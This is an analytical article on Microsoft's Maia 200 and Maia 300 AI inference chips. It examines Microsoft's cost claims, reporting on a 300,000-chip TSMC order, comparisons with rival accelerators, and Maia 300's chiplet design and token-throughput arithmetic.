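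The Hot Chips talk included some measured results. When multiplying large matrices, Maia 200 came very close to its theoretical limit, whether memory or arithmetic was the bottleneck. Attention is harder to run at full speed because it mixes multiplication with other calculations. It reached at most 1.65 petaFLOPS, a third of the chip's FP8 peak and a sixth of its FP4 peak. Microsoft made these measurements itself, and the results that ServeTheHome reports are for single operations. They show that the hardware works as designed, but not how many tokens per second a customer would get from GPT-5.2, or at what price.

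Microsoft's launch comparison also left out Nvidia. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, considered Maia 200 technically competitive with Google's and Amazon's chips. The firm said custom chips are generally slower than Nvidia's best GPUs but typically offer much better value for money. Comparing cost with Nvidia therefore matters more to Microsoft than comparing speed.

### What Microsoft said about cost

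Microsoft repeated its main claim about cost for six months, with small changes in wording. The dates after the launch are those of its quarterly investor calls.

| Date in 2026 | Microsoft's claim for Maia 200 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 30% better performance per dollar | Latest generation of hardware in its fleet |
| 28 January | Over 30% improved total cost of ownership | Latest generation of hardware in its fleet |
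| 29 April | Over 30% more tokens per dollar | Latest chips in its fleet |
| 29 July | 30% better performance per dollar | Latest generation of hardware in its fleet |
| 29 July | 40% better performance per watt with Microsoft's own MAI models | Not stated |

Getting 30% more tokens per dollar lowers the cost of each token by 23%, whereas cutting the total cost of the same work by 30% lets a dollar buy 43% more. When Microsoft (2026) described an "improved" total cost of ownership in January, it may have been rewording the launch claim, since the number was the same.

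Microsoft also did not name the hardware in the comparison. NAND Research points out that the claim would have little practical use if the baseline were Maia 100, which was never generally available to cloud customers. Maia 100 seems an unlikely baseline, because Microsoft had since installed many newer GPUs, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation. "Latest generation" most naturally refers to Blackwell, although it could mean an AMD chip. The baseline cannot have been Vera Rubin, because in July Nadella still described Microsoft's deployment of it as yet to come.

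A slower chip can offer better performance per dollar. An accelerator half as fast as a GPU would deliver 30% more per dollar if it cost 38% as much to buy and run. Microsoft pays Nvidia a large margin on every GPU, so much of Maia's advantage could come from its lower price.

It also matters whether Microsoft counts the cost of developing the chip, which it hasn't made clear. If a chip programme cost $1 billion, for example, that would add $20,000 per chip across 50,000 chips but $1,000 per chip across a million. Microsoft also hasn't disclosed prices, the length of the prompts or how fast each user received an answer. Speed has a large effect on cost because an operator can serve more users per chip if each accepts a slower reply.

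In August, TrendForce's *Microsoft Eyes Maia 300 Launch in Sep., Reportedly Seeks 300K TSMC Capacity* (2026) said Microsoft had reportedly told investors in July that running its own models and OpenAI's cost 30% to 40% less on Maia 200 than on Nvidia's latest chips. TrendForce took this from the website Runtimewire, which attributed it to The Information.

The range of 30% to 40%, and its application to both OpenAI and MAI models, probably come from combining two statements Nadella made on the call of 29 July (Microsoft, 2026). He first said that Maia 200 delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in the fleet and now supported both OpenAI and MAI models. Later, while discussing Microsoft's own models, he said the company was "seeing 40% better performance per watt when running MAI models on Maia 200". He did not name Nvidia in either comparison, and the 40% referred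 to electricity, not total operating cost.

Motley Fool's *Satya Nadella Said Microsoft's Own AI Chips Are Driving Up to 40%* (2026) made a similar change, presenting the 40% as an advantage over external suppliers such as Nvidia. Microsoft may have made a direct comparison to some investors elsewhere, but the call supports only the narrower claims.

The 40% improvement per watt is still significant, because it means 29% less electricity per token, or 40% more tokens from a site with a fixed power supply. Part of the gain may come from the models, since Nadella mentioned it just after saying that Microsoft designed its models and chips together.

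### Who used the chip

On 10 August The Information reported that Microsoft had so far produced tens of thousands of Maia 200 chips and that uptake had been slow. Microsoft has not published a figure. If each chip needed 2 kilowatts in total, 50,000 of them would need 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the data-centre capacity Microsoft said it added in each of the three quarters to June 2026.

The first chips went to a region near Des Moines, Iowa, and the next to one near Phoenix, Arizona. Microsoft (2026) told investors on 29 April that Maia 200 was live in both. In July, Nadella said that it "continues to scale" but named no further regions.

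At the launch, Microsoft said the chip would run several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and for Foundry, its service for customers building AI applications. The company's Superintelligence team, which develops the MAI models, would use it to produce synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Both involve generating a lot of text, so a chip designed for inference can also help train models. Nadella confirmed in July that OpenAI and MAI models were running on Maia 200, but did not say what share of Copilot's or Foundry's work the chip handled.

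In January, Microsoft invited developers, start-ups and academics to try a preview of its programming tools for Maia 200, but four months later customers still could not rent the chip itself on Azure, according to Quartz (2026).

The slow uptake is surprising, because the chip is supposed to save so much money and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on all three calls that demand exceeded available capacity. Software is one plausible reason. Developers can start from PyTorch and use Triton or Microsoft's ready-made kernels, but to get close to full speed they may have to write in NPL, a language that lets them control where data sits and when it moves. NAND Research expects moving a model to Maia 200 to take considerable engineering work, and leaving later to take more, because code tuned to the chip's memory and network is of little use elsewhere. Microsoft's own engineers have to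 do this work for Copilot, though its users don't need to know which chip it runs on.

GPU contracts may also have limited Maia's use. Hood said in January that customers had already contracted for many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, for most of the hardware's useful life. Microsoft can't simply substitute Maia for a GPU that a customer has chosen. Directions on Microsoft thought the chip would be most useful to customers who run custom models, but they would need access to it first.

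The Next Web's *Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC* (2026) describes the Maia line as widely considered less mature than its rivals, since Microsoft began years after Amazon and Google. Caution may also partly explain the small number of chips. TSMC plans capacity with its customers at least two years ahead, so Microsoft probably had to decide on much of the volume while the design still had problems. If so, low production would be weaker evidence of how well the finished chip worked.

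### Talks with Anthropic

An outside customer would let Microsoft spread its development cost over more chips. On 21 May 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in talks to rent servers with Microsoft's chips. Its sources, two people who had spoken to executives involved in the talks, said the talks were early and might not lead to an agreement, according to Rooprai's summary for Reuters.

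According to Quartz, CNBC then also reported the talks, citing a person familiar with the matter who said the companies had not finalised a deal. Microsoft told Reuters that it does not comment on rumour or speculation, and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

Anthropic had good reason to be interested. Growing use of Claude and the programming tool Claude Code was straining its capacity, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken that month of "difficulties with compute". The company was also used to working with several kinds of accelerator. In April it had agreed to use Amazon's Trainium in a ten-year deal worth more than $100 billion, and it planned to use Google's TPUs alongside Nvidia's GPUs. Adapting Claude to another chip would therefore be less of an obstacle for Anthropic than for most companies.

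Microsoft had already announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2025, and Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion on Azure. But Microsoft had too few Maia 200s to meet much of Anthropic's demand. SpaceX disclosed in May that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, which gives a sense of the scale of that demand. In August, The Information still described Anthropic as a customer Microsoft hoped to win over, this time by making Maia 300 in much larger numbers.

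## August 2026: the report of talks with TSMC, and how large 300,000 is

The figure of 300,000 chips comes from one unnamed person. It first appeared on 10 August 2026 in The Information's *Microsoft’s Homegrown AI Chip Effort Shows Signs of Life After Slow Start*, which drew mainly on two people with direct knowledge of Microsoft's plans. Both said Microsoft planned to produce significantly more of its next AI chip in 2027, hoping to persuade big cloud customers such as Anthropic to use it. Each of the more specific claims came from only one of the two.

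### What each source told The Information

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Microsoft will raise production significantly in 2027 and hopes to win customers such as Anthropic | Both people with direct knowledge of the plans |
| It will unveil Maia 300 in the autumn, possibly in September | The first person |
| It has been in talks with TSMC over capacity for more than 300,000 chips, for delivery in 2027 | The second person |
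| It ultimately wants capacity for more than a million, but component supplies and the talks with TSMC may limit it | The second person |
| It has found internally that Maia 300 performs even better than Maia 200 | One of the two |
| In late July only two data centres, both in the US, were using Maia 200 | Someone with knowledge of the situation |
| It has made tens of thousands of Maia 200s | No separate source |
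| If it wins no big outside customer, it will move more of its own AI work to Maia | No source |

The first person was right about the timing. Microsoft unveiled the chip on 12 October, in the autumn but later than the earliest date mentioned. The second person's numbers are harder to check because Microsoft doesn't share production volumes. By October it was planning to deploy possibly more than a million Maia 300s in 2027, according to *微軟推新一代AI晶片Maia 300 部分採台積電2奈米製程* (2026), in which the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 carried a news agency's summary of a Reuters report. That is much closer to the second person's long-term figure than to 300,000.

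One possible explanation is that the 300,000 chips were only part of Microsoft's plan. The second person did not say whether they would add to capacity Microsoft already held, or when in 2027 they would arrive. Because TSMC plans capacity far ahead, Microsoft had probably discussed a 2027 chip with it well before August 2026, and the talks may have been about enlarging an earlier reservation. Microsoft may also have raised its target in the following two months.

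The Information also gave a new reason for the delay of Maia 200, saying the chip had failed to meet internal goals in early tests. This is compatible with the unstable simulations the site had described a year earlier. Nadella said in June 2026 that two data centres were using Maia 200 and that more would follow, some of them abroad. By then, OpenAI, Adobe and other customers were using Microsoft's Cobalt processors, which do ordinary computing, in more than 25 data centres.

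The fallback plan would give Microsoft a use for the chips even without Anthropic. Nvidia's GPUs still ran most of the Copilot software in August. Microsoft had more demand than it could serve, so it could rent any GPUs that Maia freed from Copilot work to Azure customers. Microsoft had so far been the only user of Maia, though, and outside customers would still help to show that the chip could compete with Google's and Amazon's, which already had such customers.

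Nadella had worried for years about Microsoft's dependence on Nvidia. In a 2022 email that later appeared in court documents, he complained that "right now we are a very thin layer on top of Nvidia" and that OpenAI held all the intellectual property. He also expected a unit of Microsoft to lose $4 billion the next year. The Information could not identify the unit with certainty, but someone with knowledge of the matter told the site that Nadella meant the cost of running OpenAI's models on Azure, where Microsoft controlled neither the price of the chips nor the cost of the models.

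### Microsoft's reply

Andrew Wall, the general manager for Azure Maia, declined to comment on specific production plans. He said that Microsoft continued to invest in custom chips as part of its long-term strategy, that "the figures reported don't reflect the scale of our program", and that the company expected its Maia deployments to support demand "measured in gigawatts". The Information quoted his statement, and he gave Barron's much the same answer, according to the Taiwanese business site 台灣產經新聞網's *微軟自研AI晶片Maia 300擴產 傳台積電奪逾30萬顆大單* (2026). Reuters tried to reach TSMC outside business hours and got no answer, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft plans to unveil next-generation AI chip in September, The Information reports* (2026).

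Wall neither confirmed nor denied the talks. He didn't say which figures he was disputing, or whether they were too high or too low. In 台灣產經新聞網's Chinese version of the statement, the figures do not *fully* reflect the scale of the programme, which implies that the real ones are higher. The English version doesn't include the word "fully", but the remark about gigawatts also suggests that the real figures are higher.

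A rough calculation supports that reading. According to Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, a rack of 96 Maia 300s draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.74 kilowatts per chip, including its share of everything else in the rack. At that rate:

- 300,000 chips would fill 3,125 racks and draw about 520 megawatts, roughly half a gigawatt.
- A million chips would draw about 1.7 gigawatts.
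- Two gigawatts would be enough for about 1.15 million chips.

Cooling equipment outside the racks would also need power, so a site with a given supply would hold somewhat fewer chips. If Wall meant at least two gigawatts, that would be roughly a million chips or more. But his statement is weak evidence about 2027 in particular, because he gave no date and was describing Maia deployments in general, which could include Maia 200 and chips that come after Maia 300.

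### How other outlets turned the talks into an order

Reuters and Bloomberg both reported talks and attributed the figure of more than 300,000 chips to The Information. Neither wrote that it had confirmed the number with its own source, so the many articles that followed don't independently confirm it. Bloomberg's article, as reproduced in Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026), credited the report to "people familiar with the situation". A reader could easily conclude from this that several people had supplied the figure.

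Some outlets described the talks as an order or a target. The Next Web published the headline "Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC" and wrote of a "300,000-unit order", although the summary at the top of the article described the companies as "in talks". It also attributed the quotation "gigawatts' worth" to a Microsoft manager, but the phrase is The Information's paraphrase of Wall, who had spoken of supporting demand measured in gigawatts. Business Standard's headline called the 300,000 a target for 2027, but the Bloomberg text beneath it mentioned only discussions about capacity.

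In Taiwan, a headline in 台灣產經新聞網 said TSMC had reportedly won a big order for more than 300,000 chips. The article attributed the goal of a million to "another" source, although only one source had described Microsoft's volumes. It also predicted that the chips would bring TSMC more work on its N3 process, but Maia 300's computing chiplets use N2P. The article in cnyes' *微軟股價上漲2%* kept the two numbers separate, but the automatic summary above it combined them, so Microsoft appeared to be negotiating over capacity until 2027 with a goal of a million chips.

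The Information may have added to the confusion by referring at one point to "the order volume Microsoft is considering". A reader who took the 300,000 for an order would have overestimated how firmly Microsoft had committed itself in August and, judging by the October plan, underestimated how many chips it wanted.

Investors reacted mildly, with Microsoft's shares up about 1.3% shortly after trading began in New York, according to Business Standard. A Benzinga article carried by cnyes put the gain at 1.67%, while the Nasdaq index was down 0.25%. Benzinga linked the rise to a general appetite for big software companies as well as to the Maia plans, and the shares were already 18.6% above their average of the previous 20 days. Barchart's *Microsoft's Maia 300 Chip Targets NVIDIA's AI Dominance* argued that the chip was not moving the shares that month, because any relief for Microsoft's capital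 spending would come only in 2027 or later. Jim Hines, an analyst at the research firm IDC, saw the chip as part of a wider trend of the largest cloud companies taking over more layers of their AI infrastructure in response to rising costs, limited power and scarce supplies.

### Chip counts at Google, Amazon and Nvidia

If "tens of thousands" of Maia 200s means 50,000, then 300,000 Maia 300s would be six times as many. That increase would be large for Microsoft, though small by its rivals' standards.

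Morgan Stanley estimated that Google will produce more than 3 million TPUs in 2026 and as many as 5 million in 2027, figures that both The Information and TrendForce cited. Microsoft's 300,000 would be 6% of Google's 2027 figure, and a million would be 20%. Estimated production is not strictly comparable with capacity that Microsoft is still negotiating.

TrendForce also mentions a reported Google goal of 12 to 15 million TPUs by 2028, but doesn't make clear whether this is one year's production or a running total. If it is a running total from 2026, Google would need only 4 to 7 million in 2028, which might be little or no growth over 2027. If it is one year's production, output would have to rise to between 2.4 and 3 times the 2027 estimate. TrendForce calls the goal aggressive, which fits a one-year goal better.

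The available figures for Amazon cover only chips in use for Anthropic's Claude models, not those used by other customers or the number Amazon buys in a year. TrendForce reported, citing Amazon's cloud division, that nearly a million Trainium2 chips were training and serving Claude by August. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* puts the number of Trainium chips running Claude at over a million, without specifying the generation.

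Besides the Trainium chips, Anthropic planned to use up to a million Google TPUs. Bloomberg's article, in Business Standard, said the company had deals for 1 million Trainium chips and TPUs, which could mean a million of each or a million altogether. The Next Web shortened this to say that Anthropic already "uses" a million. Even if Microsoft supplied Anthropic with all 300,000 Maia 300s and kept none for Copilot, it would be a much smaller supplier than Amazon or Google, at least by number of chips.

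Nvidia's quarterly results give its revenue but not the number of GPUs sold, so its output has to be estimated. In the quarter to October 2026, it took in $107.6 billion from data centres, including networking equipment. If each GPU accounted for $40,000 to $60,000 of this, including its share of networking and everything else, Nvidia would have supplied 1.8 to 2.7 million GPUs in three months, or 7 to 11 million a year at the same rate. 300,000 chips would then equal 10 to 15 days of Nvidia's output. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed price and is good only to an order of magnitude.

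### Converting chips into computing power

The comparison so far counts each finished package as one accelerator, regardless of its speed or how many chiplets it contains. Accelerators differ greatly in speed, and one with more silicon and memory can do the work of several smaller ones.

The table below gives peak speeds in petaFLOPS. The figures for the first three chips come from Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026), and those for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU, come from Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft introduces newest in-house AI chip*.

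| Chip | FP4 | FP8 | BF16 (16 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 10.1 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 |

The chips' ranking depends on the number format. One Maia 200 equals 2.2 of Google's TPUs in FP4, 1.1 in FP8 and 0.55 in BF16. The B300 is about as fast as Maia 200 in FP8 and about one and a half times as fast in FP4. FP8 is the fairest single measure because all of these chips support it and none gets the advantage that Maia 200 and the B300 have in FP4.

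The conversion also needs an FP8 figure for Maia 300. Microsoft gives Maia 200's FP8 speed as 5,072 trillion operations per second (5.072 petaFLOPS), and Peddie reports that the new chip computes up to 36% faster. If the full increase applies to FP8, Maia 300 would reach 5.072 × 1.36, or about 6.9 petaFLOPS, and 300,000 chips would reach about 2.07 million petaFLOPS, or 2.07 zettaFLOPS. The next table gives the same calculation for the other programmes.

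| Programme | Number of chips | FP8 petaFLOPS per chip | Total in zettaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200, made by August 2026 | 50,000 (assumed) | 5.1 | 0.25 |
| Maia 300, under discussion for 2027 | 300,000 | Up to 6.9 | Up to 2.1 |
| Trainium2, in use for Claude | 1 million | Less than 2.5 | Less than 2.5 |
| Google TPUs, 2026 estimate | 3 million | 4.6 (assumed) | 13.8 |
| Google TPUs, 2027 estimate | 5 million | 4.6 (assumed) | 23.1 |

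Trainium2 is older and slower than Trainium3, so Trainium3's speed is an upper limit on Trainium2's. Microsoft would have only 30% as many chips as Amazon was using for Claude, but they could provide more than 80% as much FP8 arithmetic. Amazon's chips were already running, while Microsoft's would arrive during 2027. TrendForce reports that Amazon plans to launch Trainium4, made on a 2-nanometre process, by the end of 2027.

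Google's estimated 2027 output is almost 17 times as many chips as 300,000 Maia 300s and would provide about 11 times as much computing power. The table assumes that every TPU is seventh-generation, but Google is already preparing the eighth, so the 2027 total for computing power is probably too low. A million Maia 300s would give Microsoft 6.9 zettaFLOPS, or 30% of the Google figure.

Nvidia also remains well ahead. On the assumptions used above, it sells about 2 million GPUs in a quarter. At the B300's speed, these would provide 10 zettaFLOPS, nearly five times the computing power of Microsoft's 300,000 chips. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would widen the gap if they are faster in FP8.

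Peak arithmetic is still an imperfect measure for inference chips, because decode usually depends more on memory bandwidth. Maia 300 reads 18 terabytes per second from its memory and Maia 200 reads 7, so the comparison between the two generations depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | 50,000 Maia 200s | 300,000 Maia 300s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 50,000 | 300,000 | 6 times |
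| FP8 arithmetic, in zettaFLOPS | 0.25 | Up to 2.1 | Up to 8 times |
| Memory capacity, in petabytes | 10.8 | 86.4 | 8 times |
| Memory bandwidth, in petabytes per second | 350 | 5,400 | 15 times |

For decode limited by memory bandwidth, 300,000 Maia 300s would match about 770,000 Maia 200s. The gain would be smaller for prefill. None of these measures accounts for how well the software uses the hardware or how long the chips sit idle.

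The 300,000 chips would need about 520 megawatts, roughly half of the data-centre capacity that Microsoft said it was adding every three months in the first half of 2026. If it kept building at that rate, the chips would take up about an eighth of the capacity it added over the whole of 2027, so it could fit them in as long as it didn't promise the space to customers who wanted GPUs.

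## October 2026: the design of Maia 300 and its performance claims

Microsoft unveiled Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 in San Jose, at a summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Like Maia 200, the chip is for inference. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026), which quotes Yahoo Finance, Microsoft claims that a rack of 96 chips produces seven times as many tokens as a rack of Maia 200s, and 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". Peddie reports the first figure as "up to" seven times, and also reports a claim that performance per watt is more than 2.5 times Maia 200's.

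These claims are forecasts for production systems, because Microsoft won't start deploying the chip until 2027. *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026), Microsoft's description of the chip, came with a picture of a prototype.

### Four computing chiplets and faster memory

Maia 200's processor was already close to the size limit for a single chip, so Microsoft had to split Maia 300 into chiplets to add much more silicon. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the new design has four computing chiplets on TSMC's N2P process. Two more chiplets move data in and out of the package, and another manages power and collects measurements.

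Dividing the processor also saves money. A defect ruins one small chiplet instead of a whole large chip, and only the arithmetic circuits need the newest process. Circuits for memory control and external connections shrink much less from one process node to the next. Microsoft put those circuits on separate chiplets, which Peddie describes as tuned for bandwidth, connectivity and cost. An older, cheaper process would suit these chiplets.

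The table compares Maia 200 and Maia 300. The power figure for Maia 300 comes from *Microsoft Maia 300* (Schilling, 2026), and the number of memory stacks on Maia 200 comes from ServeTheHome.

| Feature | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing silicon | One chip, N3P | Four chiplets, N2P |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 gigabytes of HBM3e in six stacks | 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in eight stacks |
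| Memory bandwidth | 7 terabytes per second | 18 terabytes per second |
| Peak speed in FP4 | 10.1 petaFLOPS | Up to about 13.7 petaFLOPS (estimate) |
| Power | 750 watts | 1,000 watts |
| Chips per rack | 48 | 96 |
| Largest group of linked chips | 6,144 | 12,288 |

The estimate of peak speed is based on Peddie's statement that compute rises by up to 36%. He says this while discussing whole racks, but the figure almost certainly refers to a single chip. A Maia 300 rack holds twice as many chips as a Maia 200 rack, so if the whole rack gained only 36%, each chip would be 32% slower than a Maia 200, despite a finer process and a third more power. If each chip gains 36%, a rack has 2.7 times the compute of a Maia 200 rack.

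On that reading, arithmetic per watt barely improved, because the chip does arithmetic 36% faster but uses 33% more power. Memory bandwidth per watt nearly doubled, which is a sensible priority for decode.

Each stack of memory holds 36 gigabytes in both generations, so the extra capacity comes entirely from the two additional stacks. The extra bandwidth comes mainly from HBM4, which makes each stack almost twice as fast. Llama 3 70B takes up 35 gigabytes in FP4, which Maia 300 can read in 1.9 milliseconds. A single user could therefore get at most about 510 tokens per second from one chip, up from 200 on Maia 200.

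Larger models need several chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* includes a similar calculation for the model GLM-5 on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Together the GPUs read 64 terabytes per second, and GLM-5 needs about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token, so the server could generate at most 3,047 tokens per second for a single user. Four Maia 300s read 72 terabytes per second, which would raise the limit to about 3,400. Real systems fall well short of such limits because the chips also have to exchange results.

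### Placing data near the right chiplet

Maia 300 has four computing chiplets, and Deutscher explains that each can reach a nearby HBM stack faster than one at the other end of the package. Peddie writes that Microsoft moved from uniform to non-uniform memory, in which software can place data near the circuits that will use it. If Microsoft divided the stacks evenly, each chiplet would have two close by, with a combined 72 gigabytes of memory and 4.5 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

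Inference suits this arrangement because the weights stay the same from one token to the next. Software can split each layer of a model into four parts and store each part beside the chiplet that will multiply it. The chiplets then need to exchange only the intermediate results, which are much smaller. Key-value caches are harder to place because they grow during a conversation and disappear when it ends. If software puts data in the wrong place, the chip still computes the correct result, but more slowly.

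On Maia 200, software already plans each data transfer before the model runs. Microsoft describes Maia 300 as redesigned from the ground up (Chiappetta, 2026, *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*). That description fits the silicon better than the software, which keeps Maia 200's approach to moving data. Code tuned for Maia 200 will probably still need changes because it assumes uniform memory.

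### Formats below three bits

Maia 300 also stores numbers more compactly. It supports an enhanced version of MXFP4, a 4-bit format from the same microscaling family as Maia 100's formats. In standard MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes 4.25 bits on average.

Peddie also mentions storage formats of less than three bits, with hardware that converts them for calculation. These formats save memory and bandwidth but don't speed up the arithmetic. They would save more than a three-bit format, with which a trillion-weight model would take up 375 gigabytes instead of 500 at four bits, and the chip could read it a third faster.

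Storing weights in three or four bits also reduces precision. Before scaling, four bits can represent 16 different values and three bits only eight. Some models may tolerate this for most of their weights but not all, and engineers would have to test each model. The benefit also depends on conversation length. If the chip spends most of its time reading key-value caches, smaller weights save little unless the caches shrink too.

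Another change concerns softmax, the step in attention that turns raw scores into proportions that add up to one. Softmax requires exponentials and divisions, which the multiplication engines can't do, so faster multiplication alone would have left those engines idle for longer. On Maia 200, attention reached only a third of the chip's FP8 peak. Maia 300's more flexible vector engines have new instructions for softmax and for converting numbers to lower precision.

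### From a tray to 12,288 chips

A tray holds four Maia 300s together with a host processor, memory, storage and cooling, so Microsoft doesn't need separate trays for the host computers. A rack holds 24 of these trays and three trays of switches. According to Peddie, it draws up to 167 kilowatts. The 96 accelerators use about 1 kilowatt each, which leaves up to 71 kilowatts for everything else in the rack.

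Liquid removes more than 80% of the heat, and air cools the memory and storage. Air may therefore have to remove up to 33 kilowatts per rack. Operators can connect the racks to a building's water supply or, in an air-cooled data centre, add a heat-exchanger unit. This means Microsoft can still use older buildings, as it did with its first two chips, if they have enough power.

Maia 300 has direct links only between pairs of chips, whereas Maia 200 directly links all four chips in a server. All other traffic within the Maia 300 rack goes through six switches and electrical cables. Microsoft gave up some of the advantage of direct links, but a model can now spread over 96 chips within one rack, up from 48.

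Optical links and a second tier of switches join up to 128 racks in what Microsoft calls a superpod. Maia 200 clusters also have 128 racks, so a superpod has more chips only because each rack holds more. A full superpod would draw about 21 megawatts. Microsoft may deploy a million or more chips in 2027, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026), and one million would fill about 81 superpods.

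Like Maia 200, Maia 300 uses one Ethernet network for all its traffic. According to Deutscher, the network can split its bandwidth between traffic within racks and between racks to suit the workload.

The division is useful because there are several ways to split a model, and they put different demands on the network:

- **Tensor parallelism** divides the calculations within each layer. The chips must combine their results again and again for every token, so Microsoft keeps this traffic inside a rack.
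- **Expert parallelism** places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token has to travel to the experts it needs, which may be in other racks.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a different set of layers. A group passes its results on only when it has finished its layers, so this method also works between racks.

### One request, from prompt to answer

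Microsoft runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and can size each group independently. A service that reads long documents gets more chips for prefill, while a chat service gets more for decode. The separation also keeps long prompts from delaying answers that other users are already receiving.

Suppose a user sends a document of 128,000 tokens to Llama 3 70B, and a tray of four Maia 300s handles each phase. The weights are in FP4 and the calculations in FP8.

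1. A scheduler chooses a prefill tray. If the rack is busy or a chip has failed, it can use spare capacity in another rack of the superpod, without any change to the kernels.
2. The prefill tray processes the whole document. This takes about 39 quadrillion calculations, more than half of them for attention. Four chips would need at least 1.4 seconds at their estimated peak speed, compared with 1.9 seconds for four Maia 200s.
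3. The tray sends the key-value cache to a decode tray over the Ethernet network. The cache is 42.9 gigabytes. Even at Maia 200's network speed, the four chips could send it in about 8 milliseconds.
4. The decode tray writes the answer. For each token, it reads the weights and the cache, 78 gigabytes in total. This takes at least 1.1 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 on Maia 200.
5. When the answer is complete, the tray can delete the cache or keep it for a follow-up question.

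The transfer takes less than 1% of the time needed for prefill, so separating the phases adds little delay if the network isn't congested. The new chip speeds up decode much more than prefill. Microsoft says it designed Maia 300 for reasoning over long texts, quick chat replies and agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. All three involve a lot of decode, but a long document also needs a lot of prefill.

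### Up to seven times the tokens per rack

A Maia 300 rack has twice as many chips, so a sevenfold gain per rack means 3.5 times as many tokens per chip. Each chip has only 2.6 times the memory bandwidth and 1.36 times the arithmetic throughput, so neither increase alone explains the claim. Gains in bandwidth and arithmetic don't normally multiply, because an accelerator runs at the speed of its slower part, so it is probably a coincidence that the product of the two figures is almost exactly 3.5.

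A better explanation is that a chip has to read the weights before it can serve anyone. Let W be the size of the weights, K the size of one user's key-value cache and B the memory bandwidth. With N users, generating one token for each of them takes

T = (W + N × K) / B

and the chip produces N / T tokens per second. If the service promises each user a minimum speed, T has an upper limit. A slow chip then uses much of its time to read the weights and has little left for the caches. A faster chip reads the same weights once and can spend all the time it saves on additional users.

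The next table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B in FP4, where W is 35 gigabytes and K is 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. The calculation leaves out the network and treats memory bandwidth as the only limit on speed.

| Minimum tokens per second for each user | Total per Maia 200 | Total per Maia 300 | Gain per chip | Gain per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 12,200 | 2.7 times | 5.4 times |
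| 50 | 4,000 | 12,200 | 3.0 times | 6.0 times |
| 75 | 3,400 | 11,800 | 3.5 times | 7.0 times |
| 100 | 2,700 | 11,200 | 4.1 times | 8.3 times |

At 75 tokens per second, for instance, each chip has 13.3 milliseconds per token. Maia 200 can read 93 gigabytes in that time, enough for the weights and the caches of 45 users. Maia 300 can read 240 gigabytes, enough for 158 users. Microsoft's sevenfold gain is therefore quite possible without better software or smaller number formats, if the company chose a high enough speed. At a lower speed, the same hardware would give a five- to sixfold gain.

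The extra memory capacity matters more for larger models. A model with a trillion weights in FP4 leaves 364 gigabytes for caches on four Maia 200s and 652 gigabytes on four Maia 300s. The newer chips could therefore serve 1.8 times as many users and, with their memory full, give each user almost twice the speed. If no minimum speed is required, each chip could produce nearly 3.5 times as many tokens.

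The compact formats, the faster softmax and the larger network inside the rack could all contribute to these gains. But if Microsoft stored the weights in fewer bits on Maia 300 than on Maia 200, part of the sevenfold gain would come from lower precision. Microsoft has also been improving Maia 200's software since January, so comparing Maia 300 with Maia 200's performance at launch would overstate the improvement.

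A sevenfold gain is very unlikely for prefill, because a rack's arithmetic speed rises only 2.7 times. Suppose a service's Maia 200s spend half their time on prefill and half on decode. If prefill becomes 2.7 times faster and decode seven times faster, a Maia 300 rack can handle only about 3.9 times as many requests as a Maia 200 rack. Microsoft could adjust the number of chips for each phase, but arithmetic speed would still limit prefill.

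The performance-per-watt claim is consistent with the sevenfold claim. If output rises sevenfold and output per watt rises more than 2.5 times, a rack can draw at most 2.8 times as much power as a Maia 200 rack. The Maia 200 rack would then draw at least 60 kilowatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip including everything else in the rack, which is reasonable for a 750-watt chip. Both claims may still come from the same favourable test, so their agreement is weak evidence of performance on other workloads.

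### 40% more tokens per megawatt than an unnamed rival

Microsoft compared Maia 300 with "leading GPU-based systems" but did not name them. Deutscher thought Microsoft probably meant Nvidia's products. If so, it is unclear whether Microsoft meant Blackwell, which it already has in large numbers, or the newer Vera Rubin.

Microsoft also said that Maia 200 delivers 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs for the main AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork, Chiappetta reports. If Maia 300 is more than 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, it should produce over four times as many tokens per watt as those GPUs. Microsoft claims that Maia 300 produces only 1.4 times as many as GPU systems, so the systems in this newer comparison would have to be about three times as efficient as the GPUs in the older one.

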